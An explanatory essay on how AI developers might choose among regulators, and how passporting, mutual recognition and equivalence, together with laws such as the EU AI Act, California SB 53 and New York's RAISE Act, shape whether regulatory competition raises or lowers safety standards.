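# Jurisdiction shopping and mutual recognition in the governance of advanced AI

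## What do jurisdiction shopping, passporting and mutual recognition mean?

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to incorporate, operate or seek approval because of the local law or regulator. Companies have done it for more than a century, and states have competed to attract them. The fees, taxes and professional jobs that companies bring matter most to a small jurisdiction, meaning a state or territory whose home market is tiny compared with the market served by the firms it hosts. Developers of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) can make some of the same choices.

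The value of such a choice depends on mutual recognition, an arrangement under which states accept each other's rules, licences or test results in place of their own. Without mutual recognition, a lenient regulator's approval is valid only in that regulator's territory, but with it the same approval may open dozens of markets, including markets whose governments had no part in the decision. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether this kind of competition between jurisdictions raises or lowers standards, partly because they use the same few words for different arrangements.

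### Four choices of place

Pellworth, a hypothetical developer, incorporates in Delaware, trains its model in a data centre in Norway, has the model assessed in Estonia and sells access to it in fifty countries. Each of these four choices subjects the company to a different body of law.

A company's domicile is the place where it is legally registered, though it may have neither staff nor customers there. The domicile determines which company law applies. Delaware's statutes and courts settle what Pellworth's directors owe its shareholders, who may sue the directors, and how far the charter can bind the company to a public purpose, but they barely regulate the safety of its model.

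A company's staff and computers are subject to the territorial law of the place where they are located. Norwegian rules on planning, electricity and employment apply to Pellworth's data centre and the people who work there. Buildings and power contracts can't be moved, so the choice of location is slow to reverse, although Pellworth could train its next model somewhere else.

The home state is the state that authorises a firm or product. In the example it is Estonia, because the approving authority is Estonian. The term is misleading, since Pellworth's founders, owners and engineers may all live elsewhere. Financial law often reduces this mismatch by requiring a firm to register in the state that licenses it. A foreign group then sets up a subsidiary there, and the subsidiary's domicile is also its home state.

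Each of the fifty countries where Pellworth sells is a host state. By default, a host state's laws on product safety, consumer protection and liability for injury bind every seller in its market, wherever the seller is domiciled. A Delaware charter does not exempt Pellworth from any of these laws, and an Estonian certificate can do so only if the host has agreed to give it effect or a treaty or court requires the host to.

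### Four ways of accepting another state's decision

A host jurisdiction can give effect to a foreign decision in several ways. The OECD's *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC* (international regulatory cooperation) treats recognition of rules and recognition of conformity assessment as separate forms. Adding licences and one-sided decisions gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can refuse |
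|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of rules (*Cassis de Dijon*) | The home state | The home state; the host may examine the goods too | The host, if it can justify the refusal |
| Recognition of licences (the passport) | The members of a common regime, jointly | The home state's regulator | The home state's regulator, when the firm applies |
| Recognition of test results (the mutual recognition agreement) | The importing state | Assessors whom the exporting state designates | The importing state, for a product or an assessor |
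| Equivalence | The foreign state, measured against the host's rules | The foreign supervisor, with the host monitoring | The host, at its discretion |

**Recognition of rules** goes back to a dispute over a French blackcurrant liqueur. A Cologne company, Rewe-Zentral, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, which contains 15 to 20% alcohol. German law required at least 25% in a fruit liqueur, so the federal spirits monopoly told the company it could not sell the drink in Germany. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out drinks "lawfully produced and marketed in one of the member states". But where no common European rules exist, a state may enforce its own if they are necessary for "mandatory requirements" such as public health, tax supervision, fair trading and consumer protection.

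Germany made two arguments for applying the exception. The first was about health: weak drinks, it said, induce a tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The European Court of Justice replied that German consumers could already buy a wide range of weak drinks, and that they generally diluted much of the strong alcohol they bought. The second argument was an early statement of the fear of a race to the bottom. Tax made alcohol by far the most expensive ingredient, so a producer who used less of it gained an advantage. If any drink lawful at home could be sold everywhere, the lowest minimum strength in any member state would become the common standard, and because several states set no minimum, the requirement would lapse. The Court did not dispute this prediction, but answered that a label giving origin and strength would protect buyers well enough. That answer is a good one for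 liqueur, but weaker for a product whose risks the buyer cannot judge from a label, or whose harm falls on someone else.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019) now sets the procedure for mutual recognition of goods, or aspects of goods, that common EU rules do not cover. Goods count as lawfully marketed if they comply with the home state's rules or if the home state has no such rules. End users in the home state must also be able to obtain the goods, which stops a producer from using a state only to gain legal status for goods it sells elsewhere, though the definition sets no minimum quantity. The seller may keep the goods on the host's market while the host's authority examines them, unless the host requires prior authorisation or suspends sales for an urgent reason such as a danger to health. To refuse the goods, the host must show that the home state's rules do not protect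 the public equally and that the host's own rules are necessary and proportionate, as the European Commission's *What is Mutual Recognition?* explains. The regulation's preamble cites an evaluation from 2014–2016 which found that the principle was not working as it should and that authorities rarely gave the required notice of their refusals.

A **passport** is the right to sell in every member state of a common regime with a single authorisation from the home state. European banks, investment firms and many investment funds have one. According to the European Banking Authority's guide *Passporting and supervision of branches*, the home state's authority is solely responsible for the authorisation decision, which holds across the EU. The firm may then open a branch in a host state or serve customers there from abroad. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, calls this the "single licence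 principle" in *Passporting for credit institutions, insurance undertakings and investment firms*, and adds that the firm must first notify the supervisor of its plans.

Passporting differs from the mutual recognition in *Cassis de Dijon* because the participating states have already agreed on most of the rules. Each host state trusts the home regulator to apply them. A home state that wants to attract firms therefore has little room to offer softer law, though it can still offer a quicker licence or a lighter inspection.

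Passporting relies on trust that is harder to check at a distance. *Supervisory Briefing on triangular passporting* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes a three-country version in which a firm authorised in state A uses a branch or agent in state B to serve clients in state C. Investors in C then depend on a licence from A and on staff in B. ESMA warns that this can create difficulties for supervisors and risks for investors.

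**A mutual recognition agreement** is a treaty under which each side accepts conformity assessments by the other's bodies, usually against the importing side's rules. This is much narrower than the name suggests. In *Mutual Recognition*, the economist Jacques Pelkmans stresses that the exporter still has to meet the trading partner's technical requirements and gains only the right to prove compliance at home.

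The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) shows how mutual recognition can work. It has annexes for six sectors, including telecommunications equipment, recreational craft and medical devices, and expressly does not imply that either side accepts the other's standards. Instead, listed laboratories on either side can test products against the other side's law. Each side designates its own laboratories and must audit them regularly. The other side has 60 days to confirm or oppose a new laboratory, and can keep it off the list with a documented challenge to its competence.

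Under the treaty, either side can in effect force the suspension of a laboratory it doubts. It gives written reasons, and a sectoral committee has ten days to resolve the matter. A joint committee then has ten more. If the joint committee reaches no decision, the contesting side can have the laboratory suspended, and it can block a decision because the committee must be unanimous and each side has one vote. Regulators also keep full power over the product. They can ban or recall something that a listed laboratory has passed, provided they inform the other side within fifteen days.

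Under another clause of this treaty, an agreement between the European side and a third country creates no duty for the United States unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. A firm therefore cannot shop for approval in whichever country has the most treaties and carry it from one agreement to the next. Coverage also varies by partner. According to an OECD list of the EU's agreements, Japan's covers electrical products, telecommunications equipment and good practice in drug manufacture and laboratories, while New Zealand's extends to machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment. Switzerland's is broader still, with 20 product categories, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Technical barriers to trade* (2025). The EU and Switzerland signed an update on 2 March 2026, which is due to take effect together with a wider package of agreements, according to MedTech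 Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026).

**Equivalence** is a unilateral decision by the host that foreign rules and supervision achieve the same results as its own. The host can change its mind. EU financial law uses equivalence widely, and the European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) counted more than 280 decisions for over 30 countries. The Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* lists three tests: the foreign rules must be legally binding, authorities must supervise them effectively, and they must produce the same results as the EU's. The foreign rules need not be identical.

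The European Commission calls its equivalence decisions "unilateral and discretionary", and a country that meets every criterion has no right to a favourable decision, or even to an assessment. The Commission can limit a decision in time, attach conditions or withdraw it. Its decision on Swiss share trading, adopted in December 2018, expired on 30 June 2019. In July 2019 the Commission repealed decisions on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. The EU had tightened its own law in 2013, and some jurisdictions chose not to follow because too little business was at stake. Equivalence also tends to give firms less than a passport does. It often spares them from complying twice, but it widens their access to the market in only a few cases.

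Pellworth would find equivalence too insecure to be a good basis for a business plan. That insecurity helps the host, because a foreign state that loosens its law to attract firms puts those firms' access to the host's market at risk.

### The chain of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. The EU set its general design for this procedure in 2008, when legislators adopted two measures known together as the New Legislative Framework. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes one as model provisions for individual product laws, covering assessment procedures and the bodies that run them, and the other as the basis for accreditation. The EU's AI Act applies the same approach to high-risk AI systems.

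Suppose that a law obliges Pellworth to make its model resistant to misuse. This rule is too general to test. A standard, usually written by a private standards organisation, makes it measurable by specifying which attacks to try, how many times, and what failure rate is tolerable. An assessor runs the tests and issues a certificate. When EU law calls for an outside assessor, the assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The maker normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee. An accreditor examines the assessor and formally finds that it is competent, and this finding is called accreditation. Once products are on sale, a public authority called the market inspector checks them and can order them off the market.

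In a resolution, the European Parliament (2025) credits the framework with making EU product law more consistent and efficient, and notes that its harmonised standards are voluntary. Manufacturers may therefore prove compliance another way, although most find it easier to follow the standard.

A failure at one link can go unnoticed at the others. A strict rule protects nobody if the standard beneath it requires only trivial tests, and even a demanding standard achieves little if the assessor passes everyone. Accreditation spreads such errors across borders as well as good work. Under the European Union's 2019 regulation, authorities should not reject an accredited body's certificate on the ground that the body is incompetent, so a careless accreditor in one state becomes a problem for all of them. In March the European Commission (2026) expected to propose revisions to this framework in the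 third quarter of the year, alongside new laws on market surveillance and standardisation, under the name of a European Product Act.

### What would count as a race to the top or to the bottom

Competition between jurisdictions is called a race to the bottom when it weakens protection and a race to the top when it improves the law for its intended beneficiaries. Applying either term requires identifying those beneficiaries, who differ from one body of law to another.

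Company law mainly serves owners. If states compete for Pellworth's charter and its shareholders end up with cheaper litigation and more honest directors, that is a race to the top for them, whatever happens to anyone else. Financial regulation largely protects customers, such as a fund's investors or a broker's clients. Product law protects customers too, but also third parties who neither own the company nor buy from it. If a criminal uses Pellworth's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are third parties who had no say in the choice of Estonia.

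These interests can conflict. Suppose Estonia halves the testing it requires. Pellworth's owners gain from an earlier launch. Customers get the model sooner and perhaps cheaper, but take on some risk that they may not understand. The patients, who are third parties, bear added risk and get little in return. The same reform is then a race to the top for owners and a race to the bottom for patients, with customers in between. A study that measured only Pellworth's share price would miss most of these effects.

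The wording of the law is also an unreliable guide to how well people are protected. A looser rule can leave protection unchanged. Germany could no longer use its minimum alcohol content for liqueurs to block imports, but on the Court's reasoning a label could make up for anything buyers lost. Under a passport, protection can fall while the common rulebook stays the same, because a regulator keen to attract business may scrutinise firms less closely. The proper comparison is between the protection people actually receive and what they would have received if their own state had kept the decision.

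To count as part of a race, a change must also be caused by competition: the state must be acting to win firms from other jurisdictions or to avoid losing those it has. Governments relax rules for other reasons too, including lobbying by domestic firms and sincere doubts about whether a rule was useful.

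## When does competition between jurisdictions raise standards, and when does it lower them?

The economic case for competition between governments comes from a model of households choosing where to live. By the mid-1950s the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could set the right level of spending on public goods, such as defence, which everyone enjoys together, because people have a reason to understate what these goods are worth to them and let others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this problem shrinks when local governments provide the goods, because people can move. A family with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. Their choices reveal what they want, as purchases do in a shop. Towns also have to keep their costs down, since a city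 manager whose taxes are high compared with those of similar towns will soon lose their job.

*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) likens this result to the first welfare theorem, which says that under ideal conditions competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Tiebout's ideal conditions are demanding. Households must be able to move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They must not depend on local jobs, so Tiebout assumes they live on dividends. No town's services can help or harm its neighbours. Each town must have a best size, set by something fixed such as the length of its beach, and towns below that size must try to attract residents.

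Tiebout relaxed some of these conditions himself. The more it costs to move, the worse the match between people and towns. Spillovers between towns are a more serious problem. A town gains when its neighbour sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. Where such effects are large, Tiebout thought some form of integration might be needed, as with state police forces and the FBI.

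Companies meet several of Tiebout's conditions better than families do. Pellworth, the hypothetical AI developer, can change its domicile by filing papers, and it employs lawyers to compare the options. But a model approved in Estonia and sold in fifty countries violates the condition that one jurisdiction's choices not affect others. A developer that picks a lenient regulator can also pass much of the risk to its customers and to strangers, whereas Tiebout's households bear the risks of the town they choose, such as burglary where policing is bad.

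### Managers, shareholders and outsiders

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the best-known pessimistic theory in 1974. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein 2000) summarises his argument. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were Delaware corporations. By Cary's figures, Delaware drew about a quarter of its revenue from corporate services, so it depended on keeping its companies. Because managers decide where a company incorporates, Delaware's legislature and courts had a reason to favour them over shareholders, and Delaware would match any state that offered managers more. One of Cary's examples was Delaware's law on indemnifying directors and officers, which was broader than New York's. Cary wanted federal minimum standards to stop what he called a race for the bottom.

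The law professor Ralph Winter answered Cary in 1977. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) points out that Winter accepted much of Cary's account, agreeing that firms can change domicile at little cost and that states compete for them to raise revenue. (Loewenstein doubts that states compete this way, because most gain far more from a company's operations than from its charter.) Winter and Cary disagreed about whose preferences guide a firm's choice of state. Winter thought managers had to consider investors' preferences because they need investors' money.

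To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose Pellworth earns €100m a year for its owners and investors require a 10% return, so the company is worth €1bn. It then reincorporates in a state whose law lets managers divert €10m a year to themselves. Investors will now pay only €900m for the company. New shares raise less money, which puts Pellworth at a disadvantage against competitors with cheaper capital. The low price also attracts a buyer, who can pay a little over €900m, replace the managers, move the company to a better jurisdiction and own something worth €1bn. Managers who foresee this choose law that protects investors from the start, and states that want to attract companies offer it.

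For this to work, investors must notice the diversion and the buyer must be able to take over the company. But takeover rules are also partly state law. Bebchuk and Ferrell, in *Federalism and Takeover Law*, argue that competing states have an incentive to protect managers from takeovers too much, and that states have given managers more room to resist than even the strongest supporters of takeover defences recommended. If so, the takeover threat Winter describes is weakest in the states where shareholders most need it. If Pellworth's managers can block the buyer, the €100m gap may last for years, especially if the company doesn't need to raise new capital.

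Researchers have since tested both theories on share prices and on firms' choice of state, but such tests reveal little about the effects on people outside the company. Bebchuk (1992), in *Federalism and the Corporation*, argued that state competition fails where costs fall on people who have no say in the choice. Shareholders who dislike Pellworth's law can pay less for its shares, but hospital patients endangered by misuse of its model have no similar way to put pressure on the company. Suppose a lenient law saves Pellworth €20m a year in testing and imposes €200m a year of expected harm on strangers. At the same 10% return, the saving raises the company's value by €200m, so its owners gain from a law that does ten times as much harm each year as it saves.

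Liability can make the share price reflect some of that harm. If courts in the host states make Pellworth pay for the damage, investors will care how well it tests. This correction is incomplete because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and victims may be unable to prove where the harm came from.

Romano accepts that states provide too much of a service when they can export its costs to non-residents, but she denies that this is a significant problem in corporate law, where the costs and benefits fall on managers and shareholders. Loewenstein similarly notes that other laws, such as environmental and public safety laws, protect the general public. If they are right, even an excellent record for Delaware would be weak evidence about competition in product safety, because corporate charters seldom put strangers at risk the way an approved product can.

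### Reputation as a restraint

Romano argues that a small state's dependence on incorporation fees acts as a commitment to serve companies well, contrary to the usual suspicion that such a state will sell whatever the payers want. Delaware took an average of 17% of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000, and 20% or more from 1992. Many larger states collect more in absolute terms but would hardly miss the money. Delaware would miss it badly, and companies know this, so they can trust the state to keep its law up to date. Only a few states are small enough to make the same commitment.

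A state that depends on companies' payments is committed to the companies that pay. These companies may want the state to have a sound reputation, since a charter or certificate that nobody respects is worth little. But the state's dependence protects patients only if the companies lose something when patients are hurt, for instance because other countries stop accepting the state's approvals.

The groups that shape a state's laws may also have goals that conflict with its long-term interest. *Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) finds that interest-group politics shaped Delaware's 2025 corporate law amendments in ways that seem inconsistent with the state's declared aim of defending its franchise. The paper also favors viewing corporate law as a "differentiated product", with states serving companies that want different things, so a strict state and a lax one can both survive. This is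 harmless if buyers can tell a strict state's approval from a lax one's, but mutual recognition may give both approvals the same legal effect.

### A worked example

Sandmark, an invented small state, approves AI models for sale abroad. With strict approval it earns €20m a year. With lax approval it earns €30m, but the models it lets through cause €1bn of harm a year worldwide. Only 0.1% of that harm, or €1m, falls inside Sandmark, so it nets €29m, which is more than the €20m it earns with strict approval.

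Sandmark's government discounts future money at 5% a year. If it can keep the strict business forever, strictness is worth 20/0.05 = €400m today. Laxity is riskier, because a scandal might lead other countries to reject Sandmark's approvals. Let p be the chance of losing the business in any year, with each year's income arriving before any loss. Laxity is then worth 29/(0.05 + p), because the risk of losing the income reduces its value just as a higher discount rate would.

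If Sandmark runs no risk of losing its business, lax approval is worth €580m. It is worth about €483m at p = 1% and €290m at p = 5%. Lax and strict approval are both worth €400m when 0.05 + p = 29/400 = 0.0725, or p = 2.25%. Lax approval is therefore worth more as long as Sandmark expects to lose its business less often than about once in 44 years.

That threat is harder to create than it may look, because several things have to happen before Sandmark loses anything. Suppose the chance that serious harm comes to light is 10% each year, the chance that investigators then trace it to Sandmark's testing is 50%, and the chance that the host states act on what they learn is 40%. The product is p = 2%, and at that level lax approval still leaves Sandmark better off.

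The threshold moves with the assumptions:

- A government that thinks mainly about the next election might discount at 10%. The threshold doubles to 4.5%.
- If losing the business would also cost Sandmark a one-off €400m, because lawyers leave and public services lose their funding, the threshold falls to about 1.1%. This is Romano's argument in numbers.
- A strict Sandmark might be undercut. If it runs a 2% risk each year of losing all its developers to a laxer rival, strictness is worth only 20/0.07, or about €286m, and the threshold rises to 5.15%.
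- If 1% of the harm fell at home instead of 0.1%, the €10m cost would cancel the extra fees. With any larger share Sandmark would choose strictness even if nobody could punish it.

The last case shows why a small home market matters so much. A large country that approved the same models would suffer much of the damage itself, but someone else, usually the host states, has to make Sandmark care about it.

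Now suppose a treaty obliges the hosts to accept Sandmark's approvals and gives them no right to withdraw. Developers keep their access to foreign markets whatever Sandmark does, so p falls close to zero. Laxity is then worth €580m to Sandmark, against €400m for strictness, so Sandmark has little reason to be strict. Each year, laxity earns Sandmark an extra €10m and causes €1bn of harm worldwide. Powers to suspend assessors and ban products, like those in the 1998 transatlantic agreement, keep p above zero.

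### A game between governments and companies

Sandmark's hosts can only accept or reject its approvals. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a game in which governments and companies have more options. The paper begins with a local version, in which each government considers only its own territory.

A government first decides whether to regulate a technology that it believes harms its citizens. It normally starts with conduct inside its borders, where it has staff, information and police. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one. Evasion is hard for a carmaker, because customs officers can find and seize cars, and easier for a digital service. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright's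 fair-use defence, and Europeans could still use Google Books.

In the last step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The US Congress extended its law in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. The CLOUD Act requires US-based companies to produce data in response to a warrant, wherever they store it. The local game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

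In the global version, companies can also create the lenient jurisdictions they need by sharing their gains from evasion with a host government through taxes, well-paid jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which had more reason to cut taxes and regulatory demands further as more technology companies settled there, while other EU countries bore the losses. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives Ireland offered.

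Governments can respond by extending their laws abroad, but if many do so, companies face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties. They may have to build several versions of a product and lose economies of scale. The result depends on how much governments' preferences differ and how much scale matters to the industry.

| Global outcome | When it arises | Example | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
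| Multiple local regimes | Products are cheap to adapt, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | Potentially high |
| International harmonisation | Divergent rules are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Antitrust policy | Mostly positive, if voluntary and well informed |
| Unilateral imposition (the "Brussels effect") | Companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere | USB-C ports on iPhones | Ambiguous |
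| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content moderation | Ambiguous |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment, with occasional harmonisation, probably among allies. They think governments consider AI too important to national security to accept a worldwide agreement or another power's rules. They also warn that companies could play governments against each other, leading to a race to the bottom.

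In a shorter article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold list mutual recognition as one route to harmonisation. It can work that way when both sides already apply similar rules, or when foreign assessors test against the importing state's law. But if a host must accept approvals granted under much weaker foreign rules, recognition makes it lawful to evade the host's own rules, and the host gives up its final move in the game.

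The model is more useful for classifying possible outcomes than for predicting them. It assigns no payoffs or probabilities, so the forecast for AI depends mainly on how the three authors interpret current politics. Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful.

*Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes divided authority in both of the leading AI powers, so neither has a single government deciding its AI rules. American states lead in regulating AI while the federal government plays a limited role, and Chinese local governments carry out national AI policies and experiment with their own. Companies can therefore look for a friendlier authority without leaving the country, and a national government may be unable to promise other countries that its rules will hold everywhere within its borders.

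The assumption about scale may be too pessimistic. Training a large model is expensive, so Lancieri and colleagues infer that divergent rules would make models worse or more costly. But they also describe how developers adapt a general model to a particular task with further training that costs much less. If most national rules concern what a model may say or do for users, a developer could train once and adjust the product for each country. That would favour multiple local regimes over fragmentation. Rules about training data or the training process are harder to meet this way because they apply to the expensive initial training.

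A model built on fees cannot easily explain why some governments loosen rules. Sandmark wants revenue, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the United States and China loosen rules because officials in each fear that the other will gain a decisive lead. Lancieri and colleagues allow for this kind of rivalry, but the arithmetic of the Sandmark example does not. A large power suffers much of the harm from bad rules at home, but that does not guarantee strict rules, because it may value the lead more than avoiding the harm. Abiri thinks loosening rules for this reason is a mistake even for a government that puts the lead first, partly because the lead does not last. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% within thirteen months.

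### What the evidence can measure

These theories disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about four things that can be checked in actual cases.

**Who chooses** the jurisdiction is the easiest factor to establish. The chooser is whoever selects the jurisdiction and pays its fees, and the evidence should show whether the people the law protects can influence that choice. In Tiebout's model, households choose for themselves. In Cary's account, managers choose for shareholders, who can at least sell their shares. An AI developer chooses an approval authority for users who may never learn which one it was.

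Assessing **who is harmed** requires two estimates. The first is the share of the harm that falls on people who deal with the firm and can demand a better price or walk away, since Winter's mechanism works only for them. The second is the share that falls inside the approving state. In Sandmark's case, a 1% share at home was enough to remove the temptation to be lax, but that figure depends on how much extra revenue being lax brings.

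**How easily people can judge quality** depends on how long a bad decision takes to cause visible harm, and on whether anyone can trace that harm to the regulator or certifier responsible. Share prices can respond to a change in company law within a day, but rare disasters give much slower feedback. A regulator whose laxity raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1% would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and until a disaster happened it would probably look as good as a strict one.

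**Who can refuse** depends partly on whether the law lets a host reject a firm, a product or a whole approval system, how quickly, and on what evidence. Practice matters too, because a power that nobody expects a government to use is a weak threat. American lawyers disagree about how much an unused power achieves. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. Romano objects that any outcome could be made to fit this theory, and notes that Delaware passed a takeover statute even though SEC officials had warned that federal law would override it. Records of refusals, and of what the approving state changed afterwards, are therefore better evidence than the legal power alone.

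## Can AI firms choose their regulator, and do they?

An AI developer can choose its company law by filing papers, but it has far less choice over who regulates its products. The main AI laws apply to companies that sell in a market or train very large models, wherever they are legally based. Developers do move, and small jurisdictions try to attract them. In the cases described below, though, they were drawn mostly by capital, tax, electricity, customers or company law, and no case clearly shows a leading developer leaving a place to escape a safety rule.

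### What ties a developer to a place

Researchers and engineers have homes, families and visas, so a company cannot relocate them as easily as its registered office. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* adds that companies have headquarters, managers and shareholders, and need to do business in major economies. It predicts that AI will loosen these ties because AI agents, unlike human staff, can switch data centres. That is plausible for office work, but a company staffed by AI agents depends even more on chips.

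The best AI chips are American designs, and exporting them to many countries requires a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A developer that goes to the Gulf for cheap power still needs US approval to get its chips.

Remote computing weakens this control, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. In November 2026 the United States announced a rule against such remote access through South-east Asian data centres. The rule could end the region's data-centre boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that owners who had counted on Chinese tenants began approaching American ones.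 The price of an hour on an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, though one month of prices isn't enough to tell how much of the drop the rule caused.

Some gaps in the controls still depend on where a company is domiciled. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026).

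A data centre's location depends on electricity supply, but the company's headquarters and customers can be on another continent. Investors can have more influence than electricity supply on where a company registers. A US rule in effect since January 2025 restricts some American investment in Chinese AI (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*), so a Chinese founder who wants American money has a reason to register elsewhere.

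Released model weights are the part of AI development least tied to any one country. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy anywhere. The developer cannot recall the copies, and they still work if the developer moves or shuts down. A regulator then has to deal with the people who use the model.

For a company that sells access to its model, the hardest jurisdictions to leave are those where its customers are. The hypothetical Pellworth could leave Delaware and Norway and keep its business, but it would lose much of its revenue if it stopped selling in Europe or the United States. Lawmakers in both places have therefore written their AI rules to apply to companies that sell there.

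### Laws that reach developers wherever they are based

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, the Act applies if a Swiss recruitment agency runs an AI system in Zurich to rank job applicants and a French employer uses the rankings.

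| Law | What brings a developer within it | Size threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Selling or supplying a model or system in the EU, or having a system's output used there | 10^25 operations in training, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | Model rules since August 2025; most high-risk system rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Training a "frontier model", or starting to | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500m in annual revenue | Since January 2026 |
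| New York, RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | The same two thresholds as California | From January 2027 |

The EU has also prevented most jurisdiction shopping among its members for general-purpose models. The European Commission itself enforces the rules for these models, so a developer gains nothing by setting up in Malta instead of Germany. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so differences between those authorities could still matter.

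The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Pellworth could therefore train and test a model in a lenient country and face EU law only when it began selling in Europe. A law based on market access also protects customers better than third parties. If Pellworth never sold in Europe and nobody there used the model's output, the Act would not apply, even if criminals later stole the model and used it to attack a European hospital.

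The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, slow national preparations and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, likewise lists delays and eased requirements alongside the new bans. Fear of losing companies may have contributed, but the stated reasons would justify the delay even without foreign competition.

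By contrast, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The definition does not mention where the person incorporated or where the computers were. A company with no staff, office or customers in California could probably contest the state's authority over it, but few leading American developers are in that position.

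Pellworth also could not escape the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary, because the $500m revenue test counts affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, in a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, usually every three months, so keeping a model off the market does not remove every duty.

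New York's final version, signed in March 2026, has the same thresholds as California's law and much of the same content, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Large developers must file an ownership statement and pay part of the scheme's running costs. The regulator is therefore partly funded by fees, as Sandmark was, but a developer cannot choose to pay a laxer state's regulator instead and keep serving New York.

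Davis Polk also notes that New York's governor approved the first version on the condition that it be amended to be closer to California's law, which made the New York law softer. She signed it about a week after President Trump ordered measures against "onerous" state AI laws. Federal pressure, lobbying, a wish for consistent rules or fear that companies would leave could explain the softening, and the timing doesn't show which of them did.

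Both states let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. California must cancel the designation if the federal rule stops meeting that standard. Neither state extends this option to foreign rules, and Davis Polk found that no suitable federal rule yet existed.

### Does Europe's law spread, or do companies stay away?

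If developers follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, they gain little by choosing a lenient jurisdiction. Siegmann and Anderljung made the best-known case that this would happen with AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the EU's regime, and that the *de facto* effect was especially likely for large American companies selling systems that the Act would class as high-risk.

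The *de facto* effect depends on the cost of making two versions. Suppose Pellworth can earn €60m from Europe before compliance costs. Applying the European rule to its only model would cost €30m, including sales lost elsewhere because the model became slower. Making a separate European version would cost €45m. Pellworth would then follow the rule worldwide, because it would keep €30m rather than €15m. If the separate version cost only €15m, Pellworth would make one and sell a model that doesn't follow the rule elsewhere. If Europe were worth only €12m, both options would lose money, so Pellworth would stay out.

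Companies have often kept AI products out of the EU, at least for a while. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and released a reduced version there in March 2025. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta went further with the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in September 2024. Their licence excluded people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there.

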